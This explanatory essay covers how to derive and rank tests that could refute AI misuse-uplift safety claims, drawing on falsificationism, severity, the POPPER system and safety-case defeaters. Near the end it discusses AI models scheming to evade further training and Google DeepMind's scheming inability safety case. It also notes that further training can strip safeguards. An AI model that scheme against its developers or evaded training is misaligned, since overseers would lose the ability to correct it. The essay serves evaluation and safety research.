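# How to design and rank tests meant to refute AI safety claims

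## What it means to say a model never gives uplift

A safety claim about an AI model states that the model will not do a specified harmful thing under specified conditions. Companies that build large language models make such claims when they release a new model, and back them with tests. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes the usual routine. A laboratory assembles a set of adversarial prompts, scores the model's answers for harmfulness, compares the scores with those of earlier versions or with a threshold, and publishes the result, often in a system card, the safety document that comes with a release. Regulators have begun to treat these results as their main evidence.

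Some of the most important claims concern misuse by untrained people. Suppose a developer claims that a model M gives a novice no uplift on a hazardous task T. Uplift is the increase in a person's chance of completing a task when they have the model, over their chance with the tools they would otherwise use. The logic is the same for any hazardous task.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for experiments that give AI access to randomly chosen people, lists several other uses of the word "uplift". The research organisation RAND counts any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI Safety Institute applies the word to bad actors and harmful tasks. OpenAI rarely uses the term, but has used it to mean the change from one model version to the next. OpenAI's sense doesn't suit the claim about M, because a new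 version can improve greatly on an old one and still add nothing to what a person can do with a search engine.

Testing the claim means looking for a falsifier, an observation that would show it to be false. A test that could produce one is called a candidate test until somebody runs it. If the test produces no falsifier, the result is clean and the claim has survived. How strongly a clean result supports the claim depends partly on the test's severity, the probability that it would have produced a falsifier if the claim were false. It also helps to know beforehand what would count against the claim. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, requires a developer's report to state which results would have changed its conclusion. For full credit, the report must also disclose whether the developer registered those results in advance.

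Much of the evidence comes from red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system fail. Red teaming overlaps with elicitation, which means getting a model to show a capability or behaviour it has, for instance through better prompts, added tools or further training.

### Three claims that sound alike

That M never outputs X, that M cannot do X, and that M gives nobody uplift on X are different statements, and people often slide from one to another. (X is T, or usable instructions for it.)

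"Gives nobody uplift on X" is a claim about a model's effect on people, so refuting it takes a measured difference between people who have the model and comparable people who do not. "Never outputs X" is a claim about the model's behaviour. One output refutes it, provided the tester can reproduce that output, since scorers make mistakes. "Cannot do X" is a claim about the model's capability, so one demonstration by any method of eliciting X refutes it. Kaur calculates that if a testing procedure wrongly reports X from an incapable model with probability ε, a reproduced finding multiplies the odds that the model is capable by 1/ε, which is 20 when ε is 0.05. A clean result multiplies those odds by roughly 1 if the output is rare, because a capable model would also produce a clean result nearly every time.

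| Claim about M | What refutes it | What the refutation leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It never outputs X | One reproduced output | Whether the output helps anyone |
| It cannot do X | One demonstration, by any method | Whether the released model would do it for an ordinary user |
| It gives nobody uplift on X | A measured difference between people with and without M | How much other groups gain |

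A model will never output X if it cannot do X, but it may also never output X because it refuses to. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites evidence that further training easily removes current safeguards, so a developer whose model might leak has to care about what the model could do if it stopped refusing. Uplift is different from both capability and output, because it depends on how much the model adds to what a person could already do. M might recite something that any library holds, which gives no uplift. It might also help a novice without ever writing a sentence that a scorer would flag, by explaining background material better than the textbook does.

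### Why no single output refutes an uplift claim

Uplift is the difference between what a person can do with a model and what they could do without it, so a harmful output alone does not establish uplift. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) criticise red-teaming exercises for ending as soon as harmful content appears, and note that the reports rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with conventional tools such as web search.

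To complete T, a novice with an output from M must still understand the text, notice where it is wrong, and carry out any steps that require more than text. Suppose T has three stages, and a novice's chances of getting through them are 50%, 50% and 2%. If M raises the first chance to 100% and leaves the others unchanged, a test of the first stage alone would show a gain of 50 percentage points, while the chance of finishing T would rise from 0.5% to 1%.

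*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) describes a similar gap in biology between large gains in information, on measures that models have already saturated, and low, uncertain gains on the full chain of operations. The gains on the full chain do not rise steadily from one model generation to the next. The gap seems likely to exist, but its size is unknown because the estimates are preliminary and come from sources that measured different things.

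Even with perfect records of what a user did, testers still could not watch the same person attempt T both with M and without it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* makes this point about treatment effects in general in its glossary. A novice who finishes T with M's help might have finished anyway, so testers compare groups and estimate the difference between their success rates. The nearest exception is a task that no novice could ever complete unaided, where one novice's success with M would be enough to show uplift. But testers would have to see a person complete the task, which takes much more than getting an output from M, and someone would have to have established that the unaided chance of success is zero.

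### The claim written out

Let g stand for a group of users and a for an access condition, meaning everything about how those users reach the model: which version, with which tools, for how long. The claim that M gives at most δ of uplift on T is then

**for every g and every a: U(g,a) = P(success with M) − P(success without M) ≤ δ**

Both probabilities concern members of g who attempt T with the same time and the same ordinary resources.

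Real commitments specify some of these terms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) tracks biological and chemical capabilities among other dangers. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post about that revision, reproduces the threshold, under which a model qualifies if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known threats, relative to unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This wording specifies the baseline and g, since a novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, but it doesn't specify δ, because "meaningful" doesn't give a number. Vaccaro and colleagues quote a pledge by Anthropic to identify models that "significantly help" people deploy weapons of mass destruction, which also leaves δ unspecified.

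The date of the baseline matters because small gains can add up across releases. Suppose testers compare each new model with whatever tools people have at the time, including last year's model, and set a limit of three points. Five releases that each add two points would all pass, even though the total gain would be ten points.

Read literally, "never" means δ = 0. For a model that explains things well, this is probably false, because some novice somewhere will gain a slightly better chance of success. Measurement also can't establish it, even for a single pair (g,a). If 5% of people succeed in each of two groups of 100, the observed uplift is zero, but the 95% margin of error on the difference is about six points either way. Vaccaro and colleagues therefore ask for equivalence tests, which check whether an effect lies within bounds that the researchers set in advance, and so need a δ above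 zero.

They also measure uplift differently, as the ratio of performance with the model to performance without it. The novice who went from 0.5% to 1% has a ratio of 2 and a difference of half a percentage point, while one who went from 40% to 60% has a ratio of only 1.5 but a difference of twenty points. The difference is more useful for estimating how many extra people will succeed, because multiplying it by the number who try gives the answer. At δ = 0 the choice hardly matters, because the difference is positive exactly when the ratio is above 1, as long as the baseline is above zero.

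Because the claim covers every pair (g,a), a single pair with U(g,a) above δ refutes it, but results below δ do not prove it unless they cover every pair. When the pairs cannot be tested with human participants, a developer can calculate uplift from a model of how misuse works, as *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) does. (A safety case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.) The paper describes its uplift model as a toy with highly uncertain parameters and as one of many possible choices.

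Three terms of the formula need pinning down before anyone can test it.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that the definition of uplift should follow from an explicit risk model. For a lone actor with little skill and few resources, success could be measured simply by whether they complete the task within a given time. But the paper favors taking several measurements along the way, because they show more about where the help came from.

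Groups are harder to handle because an average near zero can hide subgroups that gain or lose a great deal. If five novices in a hundred gain forty points each and the other ninety-five gain nothing, the average gain is two points. With δ at five points, the claim then holds for novices as a group but fails for those five. Testers have to split groups by something known before the test, such as training or experience with AI, because a group picked out afterwards for its members' success will always seem to show uplift.

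The claim also needs a limit on access, a. Without one, it fails, because a person could train M on complete instructions for T and get them back, even though they would have gained nothing new. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* sets the limit at the amount of enhancement a motivated bad actor would carry out, but concedes that there is no clear boundary, because there is always some further way to improve the model's performance. One developer's policy, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), likewise ties the effort spent on elicitation to the resources of the actors in each threat model. Both rules are sensible, but they replace part of the uncertainty about the model with guesses about who the adversary is.

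### How many situations there are

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each position can hold any of 10^5 tokens, so there are (10^5)^100 = 10^500 possible 100-token prompts. A machine running a billion prompts a second since the beginning of the universe would have tried about 4 × 10^26 by now.

Nearly all of these strings are gibberish, but even the sensible ones are too numerous to test. If only three tokens made sense at each position, there would still be 3^100 prompts, or about 5 × 10^47. If the user sends ten messages of this length, the original count of 10^500 rises to 10^5000. Any text that tools return adds to the possible inputs. Repeated attempts also matter because a model usually picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently each time. Further training changes the model,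 so every possible set of training examples yields a slightly different M with its own 10^500 prompts.

There are too many cases to check them all. Testers can still learn from a sample, as pollsters do when they question a thousand voters out of fifty million. But a sample estimates an average over the population it came from, and the claim that a model never gives uplift is about every case in that population.

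The uplift claim has far fewer conditions to examine than there are prompts, because U(g,a) averages over whatever prompts people in g type. Examining each condition, however, requires an experiment with people.

### A first list of candidate tests

One way to derive tests from the formula is to fix a simple starting point and change one term at a time. In the running example, the starting point is someone with no background in the field of T who sends the released version of M a single request in English, once, with no tools attached.

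| Term | Starting point | Candidate test |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | One plain request | The same request in other words, at other levels of detail |
| Language | English | The same request in other languages |
| Length of conversation | One message | Many exchanges, with follow-up questions |
| Tools | None | M connected to search or other software |
| Further training | The released version | A version that someone has trained further |
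| Number of attempts | One | Many fresh attempts at the same request |
| User skill | No background in the field | People with basic technical training, or with practice in using models |

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a similar set of factors for experiments with people: familiarity with the model, tools and surrounding software, computing power at the time of use, further training, and repeated interaction that lets users learn. The factors of wording and language come from work on models without human participants. Kaur argues that a model which refuses a particular formulation may have learned a surface pattern, so a pass on the tested wordings may not carry over to others. Kaur bases this argument on attacks published by other researchers and did not measure the effect. The number of attempts should also vary, because a rare output is easy to miss in a small sample. If M produces X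 once in a thousand independent attempts on average, a single attempt will almost certainly not produce it, but a thousand attempts have a 63% chance of producing it at least once.

Every row has a simple test and one that takes more work. In the simple test, the tester varies the term and reads what M writes. If the term is user skill, the tester imitates the requests that a user at that skill level would make. An alarming answer refutes "never outputs X" and perhaps "cannot do X". To refute the uplift claim, the tester has to run the second test by putting people in that condition and comparing them with people who lack M.

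Reports often omit the settings. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, audited published evaluations of language models and found that only 21.2% of full-text articles on reasoning models, which can work through a problem at length before answering, disclosed whether the researchers had switched that mode on. In their view, a claim about what a model can do applies only to one test configuration if it omits how the testers elicited the capability.

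Changing one term at a time can miss failures that appear only when terms combine. With five settings for each of the seven terms, this method takes 29 tests, counting the starting point, while testing every combination takes 78,125. Small shortfalls also multiply. Gringras and Salahshoor calculate that if nine settings each let a model show 95% of what it could do, the tester sees 63% of its capability, and at 90% each, only 39%. The calculation treats the settings as independent, which they flag as a simplification, since in practice a strong setting can make up for a weak one. Settings can also combine to produce a failure, so M could give clean results on all seven rows and still fail when a user with some training has tools and a long conversation at once.

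## The view that only severe tests count

A clean result on any row of that list supports the claim about M only if the test was severe, meaning that an unsafe model would probably have failed it. The idea goes back to the philosopher Karl Popper, who argued in 1934 that scientists test theories by trying to refute them. Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, later gave it a statistical form. On the view that grew out of their work, passing a test that wasn't severe provides no support for a claim.

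### Refuting a universal claim

In *A Survey of Some Fundamental Problems*, Popper argues that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but a single black one refutes it. He traces this asymmetry to the logical form of universal statements, which observations can contradict but never establish. The claim about M is also universal, since it covers every pair (g,a), so failing to find a counterexample can't establish it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* similarly points out that failing to see a unicorn in a particular place doesn't show that nobody could see one elsewhere.

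In *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1959), Popper calls the observations that a theory rules out its potential falsifiers. A bolder theory rules out more, so it is easier to refute and more informative. Buchholz and Raidl (2022) repeat his example in *A Falsificationist Account of Artificial Neural Networks*. The guess that a natural law has the shape of a straight line is easier to refute than the guess that it is a parabola, because Popper counts straight lines as special cases of parabolas. In the same way, the safety claim "at most two points of uplift in any language" is bolder than "at most five points in English".

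A developer can protect a claim from refutation by shrinking it or by leaving it vague. Popper (1962), in *Science: Conjectures and Refutations*, describes admirers of Marx, Freud and Adler who saw confirmation in whatever happened. A promise of no "meaningful" uplift carries a similar risk, because the developer can dismiss any measured gain as not meaningful.

Popper says that a theory which withstands severe tests has "proved its mettle", and calls it corroborated. Corroboration is a record of past tests. As İşcan (2026) stresses in *Scaffold, Not Vocabulary?*, Popper did not mean it as a probability that the theory is true. He argued that anyone who moves from past observations to "this theory is probably true" needs a principle to justify that step, and that justifying the principle takes a further principle, and so on without end. Many statisticians are not persuaded and assign probabilities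 to theories anyway. On Popper's account, though, a developer can list the tests that M has survived but can't conclude that M is 95% likely to be safe.

### Severity in numbers

Popper's logic doesn't quite fit the uplift claim, because U(g,a) is a difference between two probabilities, and no count of successes strictly contradicts U ≤ δ. If 40 of 400 novices succeed with M and 20 of 400 succeed without it, M may have helped, or the first group may have been lucky. Buchholz and Raidl note that Popper's account doesn't extend directly to probabilistic hypotheses.

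Mayo's severity requirement, which she developed with the economist Aris Spanos, deals with results of this kind. A claim H passes a severe test with result x if two conditions hold:

1. x fits H.
2. **P(the test gives a result that fits H less well than x does; H is false)** is high.

The probability in the second condition is the severity. The semicolon means that the tester calculates it assuming H is false, without having to say how likely H is.

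A developer could weakly test the claim that the released version of M gives novices at most five points of uplift by sending M a fixed set of 200 requests for T and having a scorer check the answers. Suppose the scorer flags none. The claim could still be false because M gives usable instructions about once in a thousand requests, and a persistent novice could keep asking until it does. The test had an 18% chance of catching this flaw. The claim could also be false because M explains the background to T unusually well. The test could not have caught this, because the scorer looks only for instructions.

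To test the claim severely, the developer randomly splits 800 novices into two groups of 400 and gives one group M. Suppose 24 people succeed with M and 20 without, a difference of one percentage point. If M raised the success rate from 5% to 10%, a trial of this size would show a difference larger than one point about 98% of the time, and a bigger effect would be even easier to detect. The claim "at most five points" therefore passes with a severity of about 98%. The same data give much less support to bolder claims, with a severity of about 70% for "at most two points" and 23% for "no uplift at all".

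### Deriving, ranking and reading tests

On this view, a tester supposes that the claim is false in some particular way, works out what people would then observe, and writes that observation down as the falsifier before running the test. For the trial, the falsifier might be a difference whose 95% interval lies entirely above five points in each of two separate trials. The second trial is included because Popper thought that a few stray observations don't falsify a theory and asked for a reproducible effect.

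The tester has to commit in advance because many choices in the analysis have more than one defensible option. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two AI agents (language models that write and run code by themselves) the same US health survey and opposite goals. The first agent found that people with more vitamin D in their blood scored slightly lower on a depression questionnaire, by 0.045 points for every 10 nmol/L (p = 0.0006). The second found no association (p = 0.855). The agents had made different choices, such as whom to include and what to adjust for.

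The conflict is milder than it looks from the p-values. In the same units, the second agent's 95% interval runs from −0.050 to +0.060, which includes the first agent's estimate. But a developer who already has the results of an uplift trial has the same freedom to decide which participants counted as novices, or how much of T a person had to finish.

Fa and Culjak propose a "falsification-first" standard, under which anyone who presents a non-experimental result produced with an agent's help must also present serious attempts to refute it. They argue that agents have made such attempts almost effortless. They didn't test the standard, and İşcan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that telling a model to think like Popper is enough. İşcan gave a very small coding model a long set of Popperian instructions and allowed it eight attempts at each problem. The model solved 56.7% of the problems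 whether it saw the full instructions or only their section headings, compared with 34.8% when it had no instructions. İşcan tested a weak model on writing code, so the result may not carry over to designing tests with a strong one.

Testers then rank the tests by severity. This is easy when two tests look for the same flaw, and here the trial is clearly more severe than the 200 requests. But a test has a separate severity for each way the claim could be false. The trial has high severity against uplift from the released version and none against uplift that appears only after somebody trains M further. A test of the retrained version might be severe only against the second kind of uplift, and severity alone doesn't tell a tester which test to run first. That choice depends on how harmful each flaw is and how likely it is, and Mayo meant her requirement to work without judging how likely a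 flaw is. The severity of many tests is also unknown until someone plants a flaw and sees whether the test finds it.

Passing a test is evidence for the claim only against flaws that the test would probably have caught. The trial supports a limit of five points for novices like the participants who have the same access. It is no evidence for the claim about people with some training, and the 200 clean answers add almost no evidence.

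### The POPPER system

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built a system called POPPER that designs and runs a series of falsification experiments. A user gives it a hypothesis, for instance that the gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. POPPER then tries to refute the null hypothesis, which here is that the gene does no such thing, and counts the user's hypothesis as validated if it succeeds. Each round has four steps:

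1. A design agent proposes a statement that should hold if the null hypothesis is true, together with a test of it. The agent sees the names of the available tables and columns but not the data, so it can't pick a test to suit the results.
2. Another model checks whether the statement really follows from the null hypothesis, and discards it if not.
3. An execution agent runs the test and reports a p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if the statement is true.
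4. POPPER converts the p-value into an e-value, **e = κp^(κ−1)** with κ between 0 and 1, and multiplies it by the e-values from earlier rounds. If the product reaches 1/α, POPPER rejects the null hypothesis. Otherwise it starts another round, up to a fixed limit.

An e-value works like the payout on a one-dollar bet against the null hypothesis. If the null hypothesis is true, each dollar bet pays back at most a dollar on average, so a gambler who keeps reinvesting has at most a 10% chance of ever turning one dollar into ten. With α = 0.1, POPPER therefore rejects a true null hypothesis at most 10% of the time, even though it checks the total after every round to decide whether to continue.

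For ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1 and an e-value of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088, which raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value, and the fourth gave p = 0.00047, for a final total of 30.78. This total fits the formula only if the failed third test also halved it, but it would have passed 10 with or without that halving.

Huang and colleagues tested POPPER on 86 hypotheses from published research and on two sets of hypotheses about genes. They made false cases by shuffling the data so that no real relationship remained. The table shows the lowest and highest rates across the three benchmarks.

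| Version | False hypotheses validated | True hypotheses validated |
|---|---|---|
| POPPER | 8.2–10.3% | 58.0–63.8% |
| Without the relevance check in step 2 | 13.4–34.0% | 61.0–89.7% |
| Combining p-values by Fisher's older method | 17.3–31.1% | 65.0–80.0% |

The 10.3% error rate is slightly above the target but within the variation between runs. The relevance check and the e-values provide most of the protection, since the error rate rises well above 10% when either is missing. Nine computational biologists, who shared 18 of the tasks, had similar error rates and took 9.7 times as long. This comparison used only nine true and nine false hypotheses, so it could easily have missed a large difference and is weak evidence that POPPER matches experts.

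In 128 failed runs, the most common problems were misread p-values (35.9%) and tests that couldn't effectively address the hypothesis (28.1%). *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, finds the same weakness more widely. Agents now routinely compute p-values, but they have no comparable method for deciding whether a test is appropriate or large enough. Fa and Culjak add that POPPER has so far only reanalysed existing databases. Testing an uplift claim would need new experiments with people.

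A tester could still use POPPER on M, with "M gives novices uplift" as the hypothesis and "M gives them none" as the null. The guarantee would then limit false alarms, but the developer also needs to know how often POPPER misses real uplift. POPPER missed 36% to 42% of the true hypotheses in these benchmarks. If it missed real uplift at the same rate, a run that found no uplift would have a severity of only about 60%.

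A tester who wants the guarantee to limit false reassurance can make "M gives more than δ of uplift" the null hypothesis, but only for a single group and access condition chosen in advance. If the null hypothesis is instead "M gives more than δ of uplift to some group under some condition", every experiment should fail the relevance check. Uplift for some group doesn't imply a visible difference in any particular trial, so refuting the prediction for one trial wouldn't refute the null hypothesis.

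### Making the flaw the null hypothesis

Coston (2026), in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*, applies this reversal to the narrower claim that an algorithm predicts its intended outcome better than something it shouldn't predict, such as race. The null hypothesis is that this claim is false. A tester first recalibrates the algorithm's scores separately for each outcome, then compares the prediction errors person by person. The algorithm passes only if the tester can reject the null hypothesis at the 5% level. If the test's assumptions hold, an algorithm for which the claim is false passes at most 5% of the time, so a pass has a severity of at least 95%. Coston treats failure to pass as inconclusive, because the sample may have been too small.

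Coston tried the test on a model that predicts law students' first-year grades from their admission test scores and earlier grades. The model passed for gender but not for race. For 91% of the students, it predicted race better than any measure of academic success. A version trained to hide race didn't pass either. On COMPAS, a score used to predict reoffending, the test for race gave p = 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, so it narrowly failed to establish the claim.

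Unequal base rates may explain the law school result, which would make it less worrying. In these data, 93% of people are white, while the grade outcome splits people at the median. After recalibration, even a score containing no information would have an average log loss (a standard measure of prediction error) of about 0.25 for race and 0.69 for grades, so it would also seem to predict race better. Coston recalibrates partly to remove the effects of unequal base rates, but recalibration does not remove this effect.

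### Blaming the test

The physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine made the general point that nobody can test a claim by itself, because every test also relies on assumptions about instruments, procedures and background conditions. When the prediction fails, it follows only that the claim or at least one of those assumptions is false. If novices with M do far better than those without it, the developer can reply that the comparison group had poor internet access, that some participants weren't really novices, or that the judges were too generous.

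Popper conceded that a determined defender can always escape refutation in this way, so he proposed rules for how scientists should behave. One is that they may add an assumption to save a theory only if it makes the theory easier to test. He accepted Pauli's exclusion principle in physics for this reason. He rejected the hypothesis that moving objects contract because he thought it explained away an awkward experimental result and predicted nothing new. Under this rule, a developer who blames generous judges has to let new judges mark the same work without knowing who used M. A developer who changes the definition of "novice" has made a new claim and has to test it from the beginning.

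Imre Lakatos, a philosopher who revised Popper's account, judged sequences of theories rather than single theories. As Buchholz and Raidl explain, he held that scientists reject a theory when they replace it with a rival that has more empirical content and also fits the evidence. This describes the history of physics better than Popper's rules do, but it suits safety decisions badly, because a developer who sees strong evidence of uplift shouldn't wait for a better theory of M before withholding the model.

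In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge* (1996), Mayo answers that each assumption should get its own severe test. The tester of M can measure the participants' knowledge before the trial, log what the comparison group could access, and have a second panel mark a sample of the work. If each check would probably have exposed a fault and none did, the developer has little left to blame except M. This seems the most useful of the three replies, because an uplift trial makes fairly few assumptions and people can check them with ordinary effort.

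Reassuring results also depend on assumptions. If the participants never learned to use M properly, or gave up early because they had nothing at stake, the trial would have shown little difference even for a dangerous model. Developers have much more motive to look for such faults after an alarming result than after a reassuring one, so testers need to decide what to check before they see the result.

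## The view that tests should target the doubts in a safety argument

To decide in advance what to check, a developer needs a list of everything the claim about M depends on. Writing a safety case produces much of that list, because the developer has to set out each step from the evidence to the conclusion that the system is safe enough. On this view, testers write down their reasons for doubting each step and design a test for each doubt.

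### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case is usually structured as a tree. The main claim is at the top, and the developer splits it into narrower claims until evidence can support each one directly. Arguments explain why each claim follows from the claims or evidence below it. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) stress in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that test results alone are not a safety case, because the developer also has to explain why the results are enough. Reviewers assume the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise.

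An inability argument is an argument that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if it tries. *Safety Case Template for Frontier AI* (Goemans et al., 2024) provides a template of this kind for cyberattacks. It lists ways harm could occur and uses test tasks as proxies for them. UK AISI, the British government's AI institute, explains that the template needs to cover only the easiest of these, because a system that fails at them is very likely incapable of harder ones. This shortcut works only if the developer knows what is easy for a model, which is often different from what is easy for people.

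Inability arguments still hold if somebody removes the model's refusals or other safeguards, but they fail as soon as the model gains the missing ability.

### Three kinds of defeater

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim, its evidence, or the step from the evidence to the claim. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) illustrates the three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird.

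- A rebutting defeater is a counterexample to the claim: Tweety is a penguin.
- An undermining defeater attacks the evidence: Tweety is actually a bat.
- An undercutting defeater accepts the evidence but attacks the step to the conclusion: Tweety belongs to a species that flies, but is still too young.

Confirming a rebutting defeater falsifies the claim, while confirming an undermining or undercutting defeater only removes a reason to believe it.

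### A tree for the claim about M

In the earlier example, unaided novices pass the three stages of T 50%, 50% and 2% of the time. A developer could argue that M cannot help with stage three. Even perfect help with the other two stages would then raise a novice's chance of finishing from 0.5% to 2%, a gain of 1.5 percentage points, which is below the limit of five. The gain would exceed five points only if unaided novices passed stage three more than 6.7% of the time.

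| Node | Doubt | Kind | Candidate test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim: M gives novices at most five points of uplift on T | Some group of novices gains more | Rebutting | Run a randomised trial with that group |
| Argument: M cannot help with stage three, so it adds little | M may show novices a way to finish T without stage three | Undercutting | Ask experts to look for such a way with M |
| Claim: M cannot help with stage three | M can help once it has tools | Rebutting | Give M tools and have experts elicit its best work on stage three |
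| Argument: a model that fails questions about stage three cannot help with it | M may help over a long conversation | Undercutting | Compare novices with and without M on stage three alone |
| Evidence: M failed 200 questions about stage three | The scorer marked good answers as wrong | Undermining | Have experts re-mark a sample without seeing the scores |
| Claim: unaided novices pass stage three 2% of the time | Novices who search well pass more often | Rebutting | Give skilled searchers stage three without M |
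| Argument: the novices in one study represent novices in general | They all came from one university | Undercutting | Repeat the study elsewhere |
| Evidence: 2 of 100 novices passed stage three in that study | Many gave up because they had nothing at stake | Undermining | Repeat the study with a reward for finishing |

The candidate tests that came from the uplift formula varied how people use M. Half of the tests in this table don't require running M, because the safety case also depends on the scorer and on what novices can do unaided. The narrower tests are also useful when a full trial would be too slow or too dangerous, and a failure in one shows which part of the argument is wrong.

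### Fixed prompts that add doubts

People have trouble noticing what their own arguments leave out. Engineers in other industries deal with this by working through fixed prompts. In a HAZOP (hazard and operability study), which comes from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant's design piece by piece and applies guide words such as "no", "more", "late", "part of" and "as well as". When the team applies "more" to a pipe, they ask what happens if too much liquid flows through it.

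The same words work on the nodes of an argument, such as the claim that M cannot help with stage three. "As well as" suggests a novice who uses M together with another model that can help with that stage. "Late" suggests an ability that M gains after release, when somebody connects it to a new tool. "Part of" suggests a novice who does part of T and pays a skilled person to do stage three. If the skilled person always succeeds, the novice finishes T 25% of the time without M and up to 100% of the time with it. A model that adds at most 1.5 points for a novice working alone could therefore add 75 points for one who has help. The developer has to test this case or say that the claim doesn't cover it.

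STPA (system-theoretic process analysis) starts from a diagram of who controls what. For each control action, the analyst asks what happens if somebody fails to take it, takes it when they shouldn't, takes it too early or too late, or stops it too soon. Suppose the developer promises to retest M whenever it gives M a new tool. If the retest comes a month late, users spend that month on an untested version. A tester can check for such delays by comparing the dates of past tool releases and retests.

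There is little evidence yet on how well these prompts work for frontier AI. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) suggest finding out what a decision-maker doesn't understand by applying HAZOP guide words to every claim, assumption and piece of evidence in a safety case. They haven't tried out their tests of understanding, and they mention STPA only as an example of how complex the analysis of a coding agent could become.

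### Counting the doubts that remain

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein also use defeaters to express confidence. Their method, now known as eliminative argumentation, draws on Francis Bacon's idea that people are justified in believing a claim only to the extent that they have eliminated reasons to doubt it. Someone who has named n doubts and eliminated i of them has a confidence of i|n, read as "i out of n". *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument* (Goodenough, 2015) describes confidence as the "absence of doubt".

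Goodenough and colleagues consider the claim that the markings on a medical device's keypad are unambiguous. Experts reviewed the design and found no ambiguities, and the logs show no user errors. They name six doubts about this evidence, for instance that the experts may have reviewed an old design or that the logs may be inaccurate. They treat four of the doubts as eliminated, which they write as 4|6. The remaining two are that the users may not have been typical and that their working conditions may not have been typical.

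On this view, a clean test result adds no confidence in a claim until someone states which doubt it eliminates. If the developer of M eliminates every doubt in the table except two, that some group gains more and that there is a way around stage three, confidence in the claim is 6|8, meaning that six of the eight doubts have been eliminated.

Goodenough and colleagues say that i|n is not a fraction and has little or nothing to do with the probability that the claim is true, so 6|8 should not be read as 75%. Some doubts matter more than others, and the two still open for M are probably the most serious in the table. The count also depends on how finely someone divides the doubts. A developer who added ninety trivial doubts and dismissed them all would turn 6|8 into 96|98, with the same two doubts still open. Goodenough and colleagues therefore care more about which doubts remain than about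 the total number.

Eliminating a doubt still takes a severe test. If two experts spend an afternoon looking for a way around stage three and find none, the count of eliminated doubts goes up by one, even though the doubt is nearly as strong as before.

### Putting probabilities on an argument

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, tried to attach probabilities to a cyber inability argument, partly to help developers choose which doubts to tackle first. They used Assurance 2.0, Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby's method for building and checking safety cases. They expanded one part of the template by Goemans and colleagues, the claim that the developer would detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline within seven days. The seven days consist of one for detection, five for updating the safety case and one for the shutdown.

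The fragment has seven components: the evidence for each of the three steps, an assumption behind each piece of evidence, and the assumption that the steps follow one another without delay. If each component holds with probability p, independently of the others, the whole fragment holds with probability p^7. A more cautious method adds up the doubts and gives a lower bound of 1 − 7(1 − p). Under either method, 95% confidence in the fragment requires about 99.3% confidence in every component. With the paper's lower illustrative values, including 60% for the evidence on detection, multiplying gives 20% and the lower bound is zero.

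A complete safety case has many more components. With thirty, each would need about 99.8%. The requirement is lower if separate lines of evidence support the same claim. If two studies would each mislead a developer 10% of the time and their errors are unrelated, both would mislead the developer only 1% of the time. Barrett and colleagues mention this possibility but leave open whether practical methods could reach the confidence needed for catastrophic risks.

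They also estimated how likely the template's own defeaters were to hold by having 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, play experts in various fields and revise their estimates over up to five rounds. The estimates for seven of the eight defeaters fell between 62% and 73%. The eighth, that models might scheme to get around further training, got 19%. Repeated runs gave similar numbers, but this shows only that the procedure is consistent. Estimates so close together give a developer little help in choosing between doubts. The method was better calibrated than the forecasting site Metaculus on 100 questions, but those questions had clear yes-or-no outcomes, which doubts about a safety case often lack.

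Practitioners are sceptical of such numbers. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and only one positively. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say the absolute values mean little and the numbers are best used to compare versions of an argument. That seems right, since a developer can learn that detection is the weakest step without believing its probability is exactly 60%.

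### What reviewers found in a published safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument about scheming, or covertly pursuing goals that conflict with the developer's intentions. The company argued that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. Such harm, it reasoned, would require both the stealth of a top human expert and basic situational awareness, meaning a working knowledge of the model's own circumstances, and the model had done poorly on tests of these abilities.

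Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months on this case. Barrett and colleagues (2026) report defeaters at several points in the tree in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. They offer two counterexamples to the claim that severe harm requires great stealth, neither of which involved anyone hiding anything. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In 2012 a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 45 minutes.

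CrowdStrike is the better counterexample, because Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold for severe harm. Both incidents were accidents, so they show that one bad change can get past ordinary checks, but not how often a deliberate saboteur would succeed without stealth.

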